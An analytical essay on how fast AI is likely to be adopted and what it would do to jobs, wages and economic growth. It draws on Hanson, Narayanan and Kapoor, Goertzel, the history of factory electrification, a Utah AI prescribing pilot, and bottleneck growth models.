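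Training gives language models an enormous number of specific tools at once, because people had already written down so much of what they know. That supports Hanson's view that accumulated content matters more than a clever design, but it undermines his conclusion that accumulating it would take centuries. Models still seem to lack the tools that nobody has recorded, and those may well continue to accumulate as slowly as he described.

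Hanson also distrusts the dates that researchers give. In one survey he mentioned to AI Impacts, researchers put the date when most people would lose their jobs about twice as far in the future as the date when computers could do nearly everything. He thought the two dates should be close, because employers will use computers for everything that computers do more cheaply. He blamed the mismatch on people's tendency to trust simple theories and neglect messy details when they think about something abstract and far away.

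Some of the gap could also be a sensible allowance for the time employers need to adopt new technology, although that alone is unlikely to account for decades.

### Automation in 832 occupations

Hanson told AI Impacts that he would like somebody to track the automation of American jobs over time as a measure of AI progress. He and Keller Scholl did some of this in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), using 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of job were between 1999 and 2019. The reports came from O*NET, an American government database that describes occupations in detail.

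They then tested how well different factors predicted a job's level of automation. These were pay, the number of people employed, two measures other researchers had designed to identify vulnerable jobs, and 251 job features from the database, such as how important it is to repeat the same tasks. Pay, employment and the two vulnerability measures together explained about 15 per cent of the variation between jobs. The 25 most useful job features explained about 55 per cent, and adding the other measures hardly increased that.

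Scholl and Hanson found that the same job features predicted automation throughout those 20 years, and that these were the features one would expect to predict automation by older, more traditional machinery. If a new kind of automation had arrived, one would expect different features to start predicting it. For example, machine learning might have automated jobs that involve recognising images, regardless of how repetitive they were. Increases in automation also did not predict changes in pay or employment.

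The jobs themselves had changed, acquiring more of the features that make automation easy. This matters for the first idea because it shows that changes in work don't always make automation harder. When a warehouse puts a barcode on every box, it changes its workers' jobs and no longer needs a machine that can recognise a box by sight. Employers can choose to make some new work more regular, and they have more reason to do so when they already own machines that can handle regular work. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats all new work as equally unfamiliar.

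The study is good evidence that there was no automation revolution before 2020. But its data end three years before ChatGPT's release, when the deep learning of the 2010s had reached few workplaces, so it doesn't show whether language models have changed the pattern. The study would be worth repeating now with the same database and method.

### A wager on common sense

Hanson has also bet on his forecasts. In 2016, he offered Chace odds of 50 to 1 against "full human level common sense AI" within a decade, and Chace accepted. The bet grew out of a May 2015 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that he expected machines to show common sense within ten years. According to Chace's *common-sense, Einstein*, Hanson would pay $5,000 if machines had common sense by 23 July 2026, and Chace would pay $100 if they didn't. At those odds, Hanson would make money on average if the chance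 of machines having common sense by then was below 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent.

Rather than define common sense precisely, they chose a judge, David Wood, who chaired the London Futurists. The date has passed, but Wood doesn't seem to have published a verdict.

Chace described common sense as having a mental model of the world that lets you predict the results of people's actions. His example, from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, was throwing a chair from a stage into the audience. A machine with common sense should be able to predict that people would put up their hands to protect themselves, and that some would be hurt or upset. Any leading language model of July 2026 could have explained this, so Chace has a strong case by that standard.

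"Full human level" is a much higher standard. That month, the best AI system still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, where earlier systems had made mistakes that almost any person would have noticed. By that standard, Hanson probably wins. Chace wrote that common sense falls far short of AGI, so a ruling in his favour wouldn't have meant that AGI had arrived.

Even so, 50 to 1 now looks too generous, because the outcome was much closer than a 2 per cent chance would suggest, whoever should be judged the winner. Hanson also offered to bet on whether AI would have a "profound" effect on the job market. That would have been a better test of his view, since he thinks jobs are a better measure of progress than demonstrations.

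### Is the past still a good guide?

Anyone who argues from past trends has to choose which trend to use. A commenter on *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thought this choice was the crux of the disagreement between Hanson and people who expect rapid change. If AI is one more technology among hundreds, its effects will probably be smaller and slower than its promoters and critics expect, but the record of other technologies is little help in predicting those effects if AI is special.

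AI may differ from earlier kinds of automation in two ways. A factory that wanted twice as many looms had to build them, whereas a company can run another copy of a program as soon as it has a computer to run it on. A loom also did only one thing, so a weaver who lost her job could look for work that no machine did yet. A program that could completely replace a paralegal could probably also do many of the other office jobs the paralegal might apply for. These differences leave people less time to move into new work and could make this wave of automation faster than earlier ones, even if each technical advance is small.

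The opinions of experienced researchers have shifted too. Goertzel, who began studying AI in the 1980s, told The Jim Rutt Show in November 2023 that he put the chance of AGI within five years at about 60 per cent. He has been optimistic for decades, so this is weak evidence by itself. METR's test results are stronger evidence. At the pace METR measured, the length of the software tasks that models can complete grows tenfold about every 14 months. Going from one-minute tasks to tasks that take a person a working year would require about five such increases, or six years. That would be the steady rise Hanson describes, but much faster than he expected.

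His forecast has held up better when measured by jobs. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, explains in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the public tends to misread rising benchmark scores as a sign that AI agents are about to take everyone's job. He accepts that this might happen, but his research group studies the other things that determine whether an agent is useful in practice. Job counts change slowly after AI gains a new ability because employers take time to use it. They are therefore a good measure of how much AI has already changed work, but they give poor early warning of future changes.

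Hanson expects change to speed up eventually. In a 2023 post, he noted that the world economy doubles about every 15 years, a fairly steady rate because most innovations are tiny compared with the whole economy. If past trends continue, he expects a transition within the next few centuries, most likely to an economy run mainly by AI. The transition would last roughly a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months or faster. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply that quotes the post, says it left its author no less worried about AI.

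Others are betting on a much earlier acceleration. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others will win $240,000 if American output per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033. If it doesn't, they will pay $60,000 to the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. Only growth above the previous peak counts, which excludes a recovery from a recession. Growth of 15 per cent a year would double output per person in about five years. At these odds, MacAskill's side would profit on average only if the chance of such growth were above 20 per cent, ten times the chance at which Hanson would have broken even with Chace.

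Either side could win that bet without settling how much general intelligence work requires. An economy that doubled by building twice as many of the same houses, cars and solar panels would grow very fast with *d* at zero, and closed-scope systems could do all the work. An economy could also stay the same size while people's work changed completely. The need for general intelligence depends on how much of the growth comes from things nobody has made before.

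In the past, a good deal of work changed as the economy grew. If new professions replaced 1.2 per cent of jobs a year while the economy doubled every 15 years, roughly 16 per cent of work was new at each doubling. This estimate is very rough, and the two figures don't describe quite the same economy. But if the ratio held after Hanson's transition and the economy doubled every three months, about half of all work would be new each year. A system that took 18 months to learn new work would be useless for most work. To miss no more than it would have at the old pace, it would have to learn new work in about nine days.

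## Once a system can do the work, what decides how fast it is used?

The spread of a working technology through firms, professions and laws is called diffusion. Diffusion took decades for both electricity and computers. If an accounting firm took nine years to start using a system, the system's ability to learn new work in nine days would make little difference to the firm.

### From invention to reorganised work

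Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades too. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that better models change the economy only after developers have turned them into products and people have changed how they work. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divided the process into four stages, with an example from software and a way to measure each:

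| Stage | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Language models | Benchmarks |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of work done with and without the product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Software made for each user or team | Economic statistics |

Each stage has its own speed limit. Developers often need to see a product in use before they can improve it, which is slow when mistakes can do serious harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing itself, because losing a game did no harm, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Much of a firm's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to learn it again in each industry, or even each firm.

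Adaptation is usually the slowest stage because it often requires many people to agree. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that adaptation to AI had not really started, even in software. Anthropic may be an exception, since its engineers now spend much of their time directing AI agents.

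### Why factories took 40 years to benefit from electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electrification of factories. In early factories, one large steam engine or water wheel drove every machine through a system of shafts and belts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how electric motors on individual machines replaced this system between 1880 and 1930.

At first, many owners installed electric motors but kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy, but energy was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. Moving materials had taken more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill.

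Electricity supplied less than 10 per cent of the power in American manufacturing in 1900, just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that manufacturing output, relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades before the 1920s and by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929.

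They attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that a steam-powered factory costs $100,000 a year to run and an electric one $80,000, and that paying for a new building of either kind adds $30,000 a year. Someone building a new factory will choose electricity, at $110,000 a year instead of $130,000. Someone who has already paid for a steam-powered factory will keep it until it wears out, because running it costs $100,000 a year and replacing it with an electric one would cost $110,000.

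Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, found other obstacles in records of individual North Carolina factories. The share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926. Corporations were more likely to electrify than partnerships or individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant also helped, but only within about 30 kilometres, since the grid was still small.

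Two of these obstacles hardly apply to AI in offices. A firm can subscribe to a language model without borrowing money, and it already has electricity and an internet connection. But replacing procedures, software and job descriptions that were designed for people can cost the firm far more than the subscription.

Electricity use grew fairly steadily, by about two percentage points a year before 1919 and three afterwards, but most of the productivity growth came in one decade. David and Wright think other changes contributed to this surge, including the end of mass immigration from Europe, which made labour more expensive. Still, this pattern suggests that a technology can spread gradually for decades and then change the economy quite suddenly. AI could do the same if firms first add it to existing jobs and only later reorganise work around it.

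### Are institutions holding AI back?

Goertzel agrees that adoption is slow. He told the Future of Life Institute Podcast in 2025 that human stupidity, culture and ego were holding AI back, and that society could already automate a large majority of jobs if it reorganised itself and had the political will to give everyone free money.

Goertzel's first example was a McDonald's drive-through. Friends of his had founded Apprente, whose software took customers' orders. He had used it and said that it worked, but that McDonald's withdrew it because of organisational issues. He thought the company could have introduced it widely five years earlier.

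The record is less favourable to the software. Fortune (2024) reported that McDonald's bought Apprente in 2019. In 2021 the company put the system's accuracy at about 85 per cent, and staff had to help with about a fifth of orders. McDonald's then developed the technology with IBM, but ended the trial in 2024. CBS News' *McDonald's ends AI drive-thru orders* reports that the results were mixed and that some customers said the system got even simple orders wrong. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* mentions scores of complaints. Goertzel pointed out that people get orders wrong too, and without their error rate it is hard to say how much worse the machine was. Its mistakes were still probably part of the reason for the delay.

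McDonald's is now trying again with Archy, a system that takes orders in English and Spanish with 90 per cent accuracy, according to *McDonald's bets $8.5 billion on a sweeping restaurant makeover* (Durbin, 2026). The American rollout will begin in 2027, according to *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (PYMNTS, 2026), eight years after McDonald's bought Apprente. Archy is part of a wider modernisation that will cost an extra $800,000 per franchised American restaurant and bring in roughly $100,000 a year. McDonald's will pay part of the cost. Without that help, a franchisee would need about eight years to recover the cost, which may help explain why McDonald's plans to phase in the changes.

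Other chains have moved faster. Checkers & Rally's uses AI to take 1.1 million drive-through orders a month, and the number that need help from staff has halved since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). So the technology was still improving at a task Goertzel considered solved.

Goertzel's other examples involve obstacles that a better model would not remove, such as professions and customers that resist change. Lawyers, he said, sometimes use a language model for two minutes and charge for an hour, while licensing rules protect them from cheaper competitors. He saw the music industry's resistance to AI the same way. Shops without cashiers have to deal with theft, and customers may feel differently about being watched by a machine than by a security guard.

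Medicine is a harder case. Goertzel had seen a chatbot in a Shanghai hospital more than ten years earlier that asked patients in the waiting room about their symptoms and suggested a diagnosis for a doctor to check. He blamed regulators for the lack of anything similar in American hospitals. But Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that shows why regulators might be cautious. It was supposed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool had learned to use antibiotic prescriptions as a clue, so in some test cases a doctor had in effect already made the diagnosis.

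How fast a system is adopted also depends on whether its failures are predictable. Suppose an AI agent handles 70 per cent of insurance claims correctly. If it always succeeds with car claims and always fails with house claims, the insurer can give it the car claims and leave the rest to people. If it fails at random, somebody has to check every claim. Narayanan said in the keynote that none of the agent benchmarks his group had looked at distinguished these cases. His group found that accuracy had risen dramatically across models from a period of about two years, but reliability, which includes this kind of consistency, had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

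Goertzel is probably right that institutions delay useful technology, sometimes for selfish reasons. But employers may also delay because a system that can do a job in a demonstration is not reliable enough for them to use, and outsiders can't easily tell the two kinds of delay apart.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah shows how a regulator can deal with this uncertainty. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The company says this is a first in the United States (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, a task close to the one that Anthropic had not yet observed Claude doing.

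Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor has to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

These numbers limit what Utah can learn. If the doctors find no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, because a system with that rate has about a 5 per cent chance of making none in 100 patients (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 500 patients without a serious mistake, the rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. A mistake that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear.

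For acne creams, that may be good enough. For a drug that can kill, a regulator might want evidence that serious mistakes affect fewer than one patient in 10,000, which would require about 30,000 patients without a serious mistake. A more intelligent system would need just as many patients to prove its safety this way. Regulators could accept a different kind of proof, since they license human doctors based on exams and supervised training. But those exams were designed to test people, and Epic's tool shows that good test results don't always carry over to hospitals.

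The pilot also shows why permission to use AI doesn't immediately save much labour. As long as a doctor approves every prescription, the company still pays for a doctor's time on every case, though perhaps only a minute or two. Most of the saving comes later, when the doctor checks only a sample.

### Wide use and few lost jobs

The number of people using AI has grown extremely fast. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures count people who have tried a product or use it occasionally. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but a survey they cite found that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was a quarter of that, 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that an hour of work with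 AI saved about 15 minutes.

People with access to a better model may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. More American doctors now use AI, but often to transcribe their notes. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

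Those figures are two years old, and businesses' spending has risen a great deal since. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, 12 times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, its customers worldwide would spend $68 billion a year. That is only about half a per cent of what American employers alone pay in wages, but the spending is growing much faster than the electrification of factories did.

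Employment has changed much less than AI use. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time on average. The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data ruled out any larger than 1 per cent. The surveys were done in 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were common.

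Young workers may be an exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers. From late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison controlled for changes that affected whole firms, so a general slump at technology companies can't easily explain the result.

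Anthropic's March 2026 study found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. But it found that people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations about 14 per cent less often than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. These findings are compatible, because an employer can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses anyone, and young people who don't get a job may study or look for other work instead of becoming unemployed.

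Wide use of AI might not reduce employment much, partly because AI often does only part of a job. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a program that somebody is accountable for. He thinks writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. If AI makes that third ten times faster and the rest stays the same, a project takes only 30 per cent less time.

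Another reason is that cheaper work can increase demand. If radiologists read each scan in half the time but hospitals order twice as many scans, the hospitals need as many radiologists as before. Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that the profession would nearly disappear within five years, but Narayanan notes that the number of radiologists has grown. He also says the number of translators has stayed roughly stable, even though machine translation was almost as good as human translation nearly ten years ago.

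Employers may also give people other work. McDonald's estimates that Archy could save at least 50 hours of labour a week in a typical restaurant, slightly more than one full-time job. Its chief financial officer said the company did not intend to reduce staffing, and that employees could spend the time on hospitality or breading chicken by hand. Employers have an obvious reason to say this, so the number of hours worked per restaurant in 2028 will be better evidence.

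Demand protects jobs only while people still do some of the work. If a machine could read scans, write the reports and take responsibility for them, hospitals could order twice as many scans without hiring another radiologist. The steady employment of radiologists is therefore good evidence about partial automation, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if a system could do the whole job.

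### Could the delay end in one large wave?

According to Goertzel, Calum Chace expects most human jobs to become obsolete at about the same time. Chace thinks employers will resist AI for a while, then all adopt it once it is so much cheaper and better that they can't ignore it. Goertzel agrees that AI must be far better or far cheaper than people to overcome employers' resistance.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker costs $60,000 a year, reorganising the firm to use AI instead costs $100,000 once, and employers want to recover that money within two years. They will switch when AI saves at least $50,000 a year, which means when it costs no more than $10,000 a year. If the price of AI starts at $40,000 a year and halves every year, nobody switches for two years, and then every employer in this position switches at once. If employers differ a lot in the wages they pay and their costs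 of reorganising, they will switch at different times.

A low price is not always enough to make employers switch to AI. If reorganising costs $150,000 and the AI can save only $120,000 in two years, employers won't switch even if the AI is free. For a wave of adoption to reach these employers, AI would have to make the reorganisation itself cheaper.

In *Lab vs. Life* (2025), an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Steve Newman suggests that AI might spread faster than earlier technologies because it could adapt itself to existing jobs. Employers had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI agent can use the same software as a human employee, read the firm's procedures and ask a colleague when something is unclear. Newman also suggests that the firms quickest to adopt AI could drive the others out of business, perhaps by disregarding rules as Uber disregarded taxi laws.

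Narayanan replies that factory owners also hoped for a drop-in replacement when they swapped steam engines for electric motors, and it didn't work. The comparison is loose, because the motors replaced engines, not workers. But to fit into an existing job, an agent must be able to learn how that workplace does things, which Patel's AI tools could not do. An agent that learned as well as a new employee would be much cheaper to introduce, but also much closer to AGI.

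Goertzel explains the possible wave by how people influence one another. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described how this can work in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a riot as his example, but firms can behave in the same way. In an industry of 100 firms, suppose the first will adopt AI whatever the others do, the second once one other firm has, the third once two others have, and so on. Each adoption then leads to the next until all 100 firms have adopted it. But if the second firm is slightly more cautious and waits for two others, nobody follows the first. An outside observer could hardly tell the two industries apart beforehand, so if adoption works like this, it will be difficult to predict when a wave will come.

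In the same 2025 interview, Goertzel said he was increasingly inclined to agree with Chace that massive job losses would come around the time of human-level AGI, which he expected within a few years. He thinks language models could do 95 per cent of jobs without AGI, but also that employers may not replace most of their workers until AGI arrives. If so, AGI would be needed in practice to overcome people's reluctance to hand over work that language models could already do.

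Even AGI would not remove every obstacle. A clinic cannot legally let a machine prescribe drugs until the state allows it, however much money that would save. Competition puts pressure on firms much more directly than on legislatures, so automation might spread quickly through advertising and accounting but advance in medicine and law only as individual rules change.

### Which data could settle it?

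Neither slow adoption so far nor the steady automation that Scholl and Hanson recorded before 2020 shows which view is right, because Chace also expects a slow start. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first without following the path of past technologies. Fast early growth is also weak evidence. If AI does 1 per cent of work and its share doubles every year, it will do 64 per cent after six years, but most technologies stop doubling at some point, and the first few years don't show when.

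A better test would directly measure the delay between AI being able to do a task and firms relying on it. For each of several hundred tasks, researchers could record when AI first matched professionals in a blind comparison, and when a tenth of the firms that do the task first let AI do it without a person checking every result. If the delay were about ten years both for tasks AI mastered in 2023 and for those it mastered in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right. If it fell to five years and then to one, a wave would become much more likely.

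Researchers could also track how much effort it takes to introduce AI, for example by asking firms how many staff hours they spent before an agent could work unsupervised. A fall in the price of the AI itself would be weaker evidence, because some employers would not switch to it even if it were free.

New firms may give the earliest warning of fast adoption because they have no old procedures to replace, just as the builder of a new factory had no old steam engine to replace. If new accounting firms needed a tenth as many people per client as established ones and were quickly taking their clients, the established firms would have to reorganise or close. But if new firms needed about as many people per client, old habits would not be the main obstacle, and it would be worth rechecking what the systems can do.

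## How fast could an economy grow if routine work were automated but discovery were not?

If every firm had reorganised and machines did all the routine work they could, while people still made the discoveries, the economy would be larger than today's. How much larger would depend heavily on the work left to people.

In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* (2026), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, gave an example from his own job. A large regression, a standard statistical calculation, would take him a lifetime by hand, but his computer can do one with a million data points in a minute. Economics hasn't advanced by anything like that factor, because other parts of research are still slow. These slow parts, called bottleneck tasks, limit the output of everything that depends on them.

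### A model with bottlenecks

Imagine an economy with many equally important tasks, and let *y* be the amount of each task that gets done. Total output is

*Y* = (average of *y*^*r* over all tasks)^(1/*r*).

The number *r* describes how well one task can make up for another. When *r* is 1, output is the ordinary average, and doing more of one task fully makes up for doing less of another. When *r* is negative, every task is essential, and output stays limited even if some tasks are done in unlimited amounts. In this example, *r* is −1 and the workers are spread evenly, so *y* is 1 for every task and output is also 1.

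If 95 per cent of tasks become free and unlimited, 1/*y* is zero for those tasks. The average of 1/*y* is then 0.05, and output rises to 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. If all the workers then move to the remaining 5 per cent of tasks, each of those tasks has 20 times as many workers. The average of 1/*y* falls to 0.0025, and output rises to 400. If only half of tasks become free, output is 2 if workers stay where they are and 4 if they move to the remaining tasks.

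Nobody knows the right value of *r*. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a value equivalent to −7/3, which makes bottlenecks tighter:

| Share of tasks that become free | *r* = −1, workers stay | *r* = −1, workers move | *r* = −7/3, workers stay | *r* = −7/3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 2 | 10 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |
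| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

Most of the gain comes from the last few per cent of tasks, so Goertzel's change from 80 to 95 per cent of jobs would matter a lot if the same shares applied to tasks. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at about a third of the economy. With their value of *r*, they calculate that making all of it free and unlimited would raise output by only 18 per cent if nothing else changed.

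The assumptions behind the 400-fold figure are extreme. Machines need chips, electricity and materials, so their work is not free or unlimited. If machines did ten times as much of the automated 95 per cent as people used to do, output would rise about 7-fold if displaced workers did not move into the remaining jobs and 10-fold if they did. The model also assumes that a former accountant would be as good at nursing or rewiring a house as experienced nurses and electricians.

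Purely cognitive work could plausibly become nearly free. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload could keep falling by a factor of at least four each year. At a factor of four, a task that costs $1 billion now would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Physical goods such as bricks and hospital beds are not getting cheaper at that rate.

Even the 400-fold increase happens only once. After the workers have moved, nothing else in the model changes, so output stays at 400. If the change took 20 years, the economy would grow by an average of 35 per cent a year and then stop growing. During those 20 years, it would be hard to tell from economic statistics alone whether the growth would last.

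In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones connect bottlenecks to an older idea called Baumol's cost disease. When an industry becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Farming, for example, employed about half of American workers two hundred years ago and about 2 per cent now. A growing share of the economy then consists of whatever is essential and hard to improve. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, yet Aghion and colleagues note that economic growth has not accelerated.

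### Where lasting growth comes from

For growth to last, people or machines must keep finding better ways to do the remaining tasks. New ideas are especially valuable because any number of firms can use the same idea at once, while only one firm at a time can use a particular truck.

In a common type of growth model, productivity *A* grows at the rate

*g* = *c* × *S* ÷ *A*^*b*,

where *S* is the amount of research, *c* is a constant, and *b* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as productivity rises. When *b* is 3, which matches the value Jones and Tonetti take from earlier research, *S* has to grow by 3 per cent a year to keep productivity growing by 1 per cent. This would help explain a puzzle that the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* raises. Economic models usually imply that more researchers bring more growth, but we have already added a great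 many researchers.

If only people do research and their number stays the same, growth slows. It falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent after 33 years and 0.25 per cent after 100. Machines that did 95 per cent of other work would make this society very rich, but they wouldn't prevent the slowdown.

People whose jobs were automated could become researchers, though. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett estimate that we spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on labour for research and development. So if everyone went into research and was as good at it as today's researchers, *S* would rise roughly 20-fold and productivity growth would jump from 1 to 20 per cent a year. But the extra researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner, and growth would fall back to 1 per cent after about 32 years. Productivity would then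 be 2.7 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times without the extra researchers.

Machines could also do part of the research. The bottleneck model applies to research tasks too, so if machines made 95 per cent of them free and the researchers moved to the rest, *S* would rise up to 400-fold. With *b* at 3, this would still be a one-off gain, eventually making productivity about 7 times what it would otherwise have been (7.4³ is about 400).

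Growth can last even if machines never do all the research, but the share done by people has to keep shrinking. Aghion and colleagues consider a case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human research tasks each year. If that fraction is 5 per cent and *r* is −1, a fixed number of researchers becomes about 10 per cent more effective every year, and productivity grows by about 3.3 per cent a year. After 50 years, people would still be doing about 8 per cent of the original research tasks.

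Finally, machines could do all the research. A better algorithm would then let the same chips run more artificial researchers, who would find still better algorithms. If *S* grows in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(1−*b*), so it rises over time when *b* is below 1 and falls when *b* is above 1. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the conventional way to find out which applies is to compare past growth in the quality of algorithms with growth in the research that produced it. If quality grew faster, *b* is below 1 for algorithms, even if it is 3 for the economy as a whole.

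Aghion and colleagues show that, in growth models, full automation can make output infinite within a finite time, which economists call a singularity. A real economy would run into some limit first. They suggest that one possible limit is the supply of ideas, since AI may be better at finding ideas but can't change which ones are there to be found. Another is physics, since even a very intelligent AI couldn't make a power plant more efficient than thermodynamics allows.

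### What would happen to wages?

In the simple model, if machines did 95 per cent of tasks for free, all the income would go to people doing the other 5 per cent, who would be extremely well paid. Wages look much less secure when the supply of machines is limited.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation and the accumulation of machines. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task people can do, the strict economic sense. The bottleneck formula can illustrate the race. Suppose machines can do a certain amount of work in total, each unit of machine work is exactly as good as a person's, and employers use whichever is cheaper. With *r* at −1, output and wages are as follows, where both start at 1:

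| Share of tasks machines can do | Output, machine capacity 4 times the workforce | Wage | Output, machine capacity 40 times the workforce | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 80% | 5 | 1 | 17.9 | 12.8 |
| 95% | 5 | 1 | 39.9 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 5 | 1 | 41 | 1 |

Wages rise at first because plentiful machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. As machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into the few that are left until those tasks are no longer scarce. The wage then falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work. With full automation and plenty of machines, output is 41 times its starting level, but a worker earns no more than at the start.

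Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finish, wages keep rising at about the pace of the past century. If machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five, output grows up to about ten times as fast, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly takes over many tasks, such as cognitive ones, but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse here too, then recover once the economy has built enough machines to make human work scarce again.

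That last scenario is the closest to Goertzel's claim that AI could do most jobs without AGI. It suggests that workers could have some very bad years before doing well in the long run. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing under AGI if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as judging and the priesthood. They also find that shortages of things like minerals could make the fall in wages worse.

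Benjamin Jones worries most about mediocre AI. In the Kellogg Insight interview, he discussed a company that replaces its call-centre staff with a system that is slightly cheaper and gives worse service. If the system were excellent and very cheap, customers would get quick answers and lower prices, and would have more to spend on things that people still produce. In the table, the two systems correspond to machine capacities of 4 and 40. When machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, the wage is 1 at the lower capacity and 12.8 at the higher.

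He would therefore like AI to be very good at whatever it takes over. This is reasonable as long as people keep some essential tasks and displaced workers can move into them, but it doesn't help if AI becomes very good at everything. In that case, Jones said, output would be enormous and the problem would be who gets the income, which governments could address by redistributing it.

### How much faster would growth be?

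The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to raise American-style growth only modestly, from about 2 per cent a year to about 2.5, because of human bottlenecks, according to the description of a May 2026 talk reproduced in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). The extra half a percentage point would make people 28 per cent richer after 50 years than they would otherwise have been. Cowen also expects AI to create two large categories of work, running experiments and gathering data for AI, both of which a closed-scope system would need people to do.

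In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) estimate a somewhat larger gain by adding up projections for 65 American industries. They find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. In their model, bottlenecks between industries matter little if workers and capital can move freely, or if customers readily switch to whatever gets cheaper.

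Before simulating future growth, Jones and Tonetti estimate how much automation contributed in the past. They find that if no further tasks had been automated after 1950, American businesses would have lost at least 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023. Automation mattered because it moved tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

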